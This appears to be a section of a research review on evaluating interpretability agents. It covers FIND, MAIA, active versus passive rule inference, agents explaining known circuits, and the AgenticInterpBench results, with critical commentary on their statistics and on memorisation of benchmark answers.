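A search found no runs of FIND with models from 2025 or 2026. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) cites the benchmark as an example of checking explanations against known functions, but reports results on other data. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) sets a similar task, in which a model queries a hidden Python function and tries to reproduce it, but uses the CodeARC benchmark.

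GPT-4's scores from 2023 therefore remain the best available for FIND, and they can't be soundly extrapolated to a current model. A new run would also need care, because the functions have been public since 2023 and a newer model may have been trained on them.

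## What has later work shown about this way of testing?

Four months after FIND appeared at NeurIPS, much of the same team applied its approach to networks that process images. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent built on GPT-4V, which takes pictures as well as text as input. Unlike FIND's agents, MAIA has tools to look up the 15 photographs in a large collection that activate a neuron most, generate new pictures from a written prompt, and edit a picture to change one detail. If a neuron seems to respond to bow ties, MAIA can generate pictures of a bow tie on a pet and on a child and compare the activations.

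### Synthetic neurons that respond to pictures

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 85 synthetic vision neurons, which they built by following FIND's procedure. Each neuron uses a pair of image-recognition models to search a picture for a stated concept and return a confidence that the concept is present. Some neurons respond to a single concept, such as stripes, and some to either of two. Others, which have no counterpart among FIND's concept modules, respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog only when there is also a leash.

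The concepts came from people's descriptions of real neurons, but the researchers kept only those that the recognition models could find reliably. They note that this excludes neurons that detect edges and neurons that respond to the wheel-and-spoke pattern common to flower petals and bicycle tyres. The synthetic neurons are therefore easy to describe, and they are probably an easier test than a random sample of real ones.

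Judges on Mechanical Turk saw the true concept and two labels, and chose the label that matched it better. They preferred MAIA's label to that of the original MILAN system, which FIND had not tested, in 73% of trials. Eight interpretability researchers also labelled a quarter of the neurons with the same tools as MAIA. The judges preferred MAIA's labels to the researchers' in 53% of trials, and the researchers' labels to MILAN's in 83%.

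The 53% is best read as a tie. Ten judges compared the labels for each of about 21 neurons (a quarter of 85), giving about 210 judgments. If the judges had no preference, any result between 43% and 57% would be unsurprising. The paper's margin of error, 0.1 percentage points, looks far too narrow for a sample this size. A forced choice also can't show that the winning label is correct. In one example, the true concept is "tail" and the two labels are "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The first is clearly better but still too narrow.

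The researchers also ran MAIA on 300 neurons from three trained image networks. These neurons have no true concept to compare labels against, so GPT-4 wrote prompts for pictures that should activate each neuron if its label was right, and the researchers measured the response. In all three networks, the pictures that matched MAIA's labels produced a higher average activation than those that matched MILAN's (3.50 versus 2.99 in ResNet-152, for example). MAIA therefore beat MILAN on both real and synthetic neurons, which is some evidence that the synthetic test can pick the better of two methods.

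That test did not include MAIA's strongest competitors. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers to mark which images contained the concept in a label, then estimated the correlation between these marks and the neuron's activations. MAIA, running on the newer GPT-4o, had an average correlation of 0.12. Two other methods did about as well, while CLIP-Dissect reached 0.16 and Linear Explanations 0.19, even though Linear Explanations can only choose labels from a fixed list. Members of the same group had developed three of the five methods, including the top two. They left MILAN out of this comparison because it scored well below MAIA in an automated screening round.

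Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods like MAIA concentrate on the inputs that activate a neuron most, so their labels are too specific to cover its weaker responses. The synthetic vision neurons could hardly have exposed this problem, because they have few weaker responses; the recognition models discard any match below a set confidence. Rott Shaham and colleagues had seen a related fault in one run, where a generated underwater picture activated a neuron more strongly than any photograph had. MAIA then stopped experimenting and wrote a label that fitted only that picture.

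### Choosing data and being given it

FIND's results left unclear how much an agent gains by choosing its own inputs, because the fixed exemplars contained hints. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) does not cite FIND, but it uses the same kind of test and makes a cleaner comparison.

They used three main kinds of hidden rule. The first was a set of 100 short programs that act on lists of numbers. The second was a set of 46 formal languages, which are rules about which strings of symbols are allowed, such as some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. The third was an equation from economics for the value of a basket of goods:

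U = (Σ aᵢxᵢʳ)^(1/r)

Here xᵢ is the quantity of good i. The model learns only which of two baskets has the higher value and has to infer the weights aᵢ and the exponent r.

In the passive condition, GPT-4o received between 2 and 100 randomly chosen examples, and its scores stopped improving after about ten. The researchers compared it with Bayesian inference, which starts from a set of possible rules and shifts probability towards those that fit each new example. The Bayesian method kept improving and ended well ahead. It had an advantage, since the researchers gave it a set of possible rules that contained the right one, but the plateau still means that GPT-4o was failing to use information in the examples. For instance, one program that GPT-4o had to infer returned the third number in a list. GPT-4o concluded that the program sorted the list and returned the third smallest number. The first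 example ruled this out, because the list began 97, 53, 5 and the output was 5, the smallest number in the list.

In the active condition, GPT-4o started with ten random examples and could then query the rule or test a prediction for up to 50 rounds. This raised its scores on all three kinds of rule. GPT-4o did worse when it was given the data from these runs as a fixed list than when it had gathered the data itself. Llama-3.3-70B gained little or nothing from GPT-4o's data but improved when it made its own queries.

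One explanation is that a query is most useful to the model whose hypothesis it was meant to test. However, the active model also stopped every five queries to write an analysis, and the passive one did not. When Geng and colleagues removed these pauses from the active condition, its score fell from 51 to 43 on programs and from 35 to 24 on formal languages. Some of the benefit of experimenting may therefore come from the extra reasoning.

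Querying didn't help with a fourth kind of rule, the winning condition of a board game. The researchers suspect that the queries were too demanding, because the model had to invent a position, propose a move and predict the result. Their scores for programs and languages come from GPT-4o, which graded each description directly against the true rule. The FIND team had rejected this method as too insensitive. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap between language models and Bayesian inference may have narrowed since then.

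### Published research as the answer key

Researchers can test an agent on parts of real networks that people have already explained, instead of on invented functions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tried this with six circuit-analysis tasks from the literature. Three members of the team had worked on FIND. The best-known task concerns a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". Most components in these circuits are attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's.

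The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, could see which words a head drew on and replace the head's output with its output on a different sentence. It made about 14 such tool calls per component. For comparison, a one-shot version of the system received a fixed batch of experimental results and had to answer straight away. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published ones. The agent did about as well as the one-shot version, and neither agreed with the experts consistently.

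The answer key also had faults, so this does not necessarily mean that the agent's experiments were worthless. An earlier study had described one head in the model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that noticed this would lose marks for disagreeing with the published label.

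Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When asked about the GPT-2 Small circuit, it listed individual heads and their roles without running an experiment. This wasn't obvious from its work on the task, because it never mentioned recognising the task, rarely used the published terms and still made mistakes. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit. On another task, Claude could guess something close to the published mechanism from the prompts alone.

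To test whether Claude was reciting from memory, the researchers blended its true experimental results with randomly shuffled ones, increasing the shuffled share in steps. Accuracy barely changed up to a shuffled share of 70%, then fell sharply. A model that relied only on memory would have done equally well at every level, so memory alone can't explain the results. Accuracy may have held steady at lower levels because Claude filled the gaps from memory, or because the true pattern was still visible through the noise. The test covered only this one sentence-completion task.

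Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answers. They swap the weights of two attention heads and see how much the network's predictions change. Swapping heads that do the same job should make little difference, so the heads that an agent groups together should be more interchangeable than those it separates. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on the five tasks tested, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.07. The measure doesn't assess the descriptions, so an agent could group the heads correctly and describe them wrongly without lowering its score.

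Models may memorise invented functions too, but a researcher can write a replacement FIND function in minutes, while analysing a real circuit usually takes several people a long time.

### Known answers inside a network

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) combined the two approaches. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, consists of 84 circuits in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The agent can look inside these networks, and the researchers know what the 163 components in the circuits do.

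They know this because each network began as a short program. A compiler turned the program into a transformer, so every step had a known location. Compiled networks have unnatural weights, however, so an earlier benchmark, InterpBench, trained more natural networks to replace them. The training tied each step of the program to a particular component and penalised any contribution from the rest of the network. Khan and colleagues traced each component back to its step and wrote a description of its role.

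One of the programs reads a string of letters and, at each letter, gives the fraction so far that are "x". For "c, x, a" the answers are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. A component in the first layer marks whether each letter is an "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks. The agent receives five examples of inputs and outputs and a list of the components that matter. It has to assign each component one of five role tags, describe what that component does, and state the overall task.

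The researchers' agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and then tests it by changing the component's output. In the example above, HyVE replaced the first component's output for an "x" with its output for another letter, and the network behaved almost exactly as if the letter had changed. If a test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE can propose another, up to three in all.

| Model running HyVE | Role tags | Descriptions | Tasks | Code runs without errors |
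|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The best score for role tags, 0.79, is less impressive than it looks. Attention heads can have only two of the five roles, and the other components, called MLPs, only the remaining three. An agent that gave every component the most common role for its type would get 104 of the 163 right, or 0.64. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

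An agent can also get a high task score without understanding the circuit, because it sees examples of the task. Khan and colleagues ran Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the circuits. It identified the task in about 77% of cases, as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model. But it ran a causal test in only 15 cases, and in 4 it never loaded the network. The description score is therefore the best guide to whether an agent understood the components. Two AI judges mark each description, with full credit if it is correct and half if it is partly correct, and the lower mark counts.

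Most of HyVE's failures occurred when it tested its hypotheses. On a sample of 17 components, a human rater found that nearly all the hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini followed from what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, with an average rating of 1.71 out of 2, but almost half of its code runs failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans averaged only 1.24. One weak plan was to switch off the averaging head and check whether the output changed. This would show that the head matters, but not whether it averages over all the letters or attends mainly to the "x"s. The two people who rated the plans often disagreed, so these ratings are rough.

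HyVE's tests made only a modest difference to its descriptions. Removing the testing stage lowered description scores by 0.01 to 0.07. Better testing might still improve the descriptions.

### One circuit from a real language model

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B, a Meta model, uses to add three numbers. Because this model was not built from a program, they had to work out the reference roles through their own experiments. One head, for instance, carries the first number to the end of the prompt, and silencing it cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 19%. Four of the ten components are decoys that carry signals resembling the answer, but removing any one of them has almost no effect.

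| Model running HyVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

In one case, Claude's first hypothesis was that one attention head mainly carried the third number. Silencing the head had no effect, so Claude proposed that it was a backup. When Claude silenced two stronger heads as well, accuracy fell further, which supported the new hypothesis.

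Gemini had the highest description score on the benchmark and the worst result here. This one case is enough to show that a good score on constructed circuits does not guarantee good explanations of a real one. A few debatable ratings could not account for the difference between eight correct descriptions and one.

But the case can't show how often such reversals happen, or whether benchmark scores usually predict performance on real circuits, because it covers only three models and one arithmetic task. The ten components are also not independent trials. Khan and colleagues attribute Gemini's errors mainly to one mistake, treating signals that correlate with the answer as if they caused it, which could ruin most of the descriptions in this circuit and do little harm in another. The reference roles are also less certain than those in the benchmark, because they rest on the researchers' interpretation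 of experiments much like HyVE's.

The benchmark may not have revealed Gemini's habit because it contains no decoys. Every component on its lists does something the network needs, so an agent that assumes this will rarely be wrong. But this can't be the full explanation, because even if Gemini misdescribed all four decoys in Llama, at least three of its seven errors were about components that do matter.

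Claude's result is not clear evidence of transfer either. Its description score on the benchmark was only 0.01 below Gemini's, yet one of the two models performed best on the real circuit and the other performed worst.
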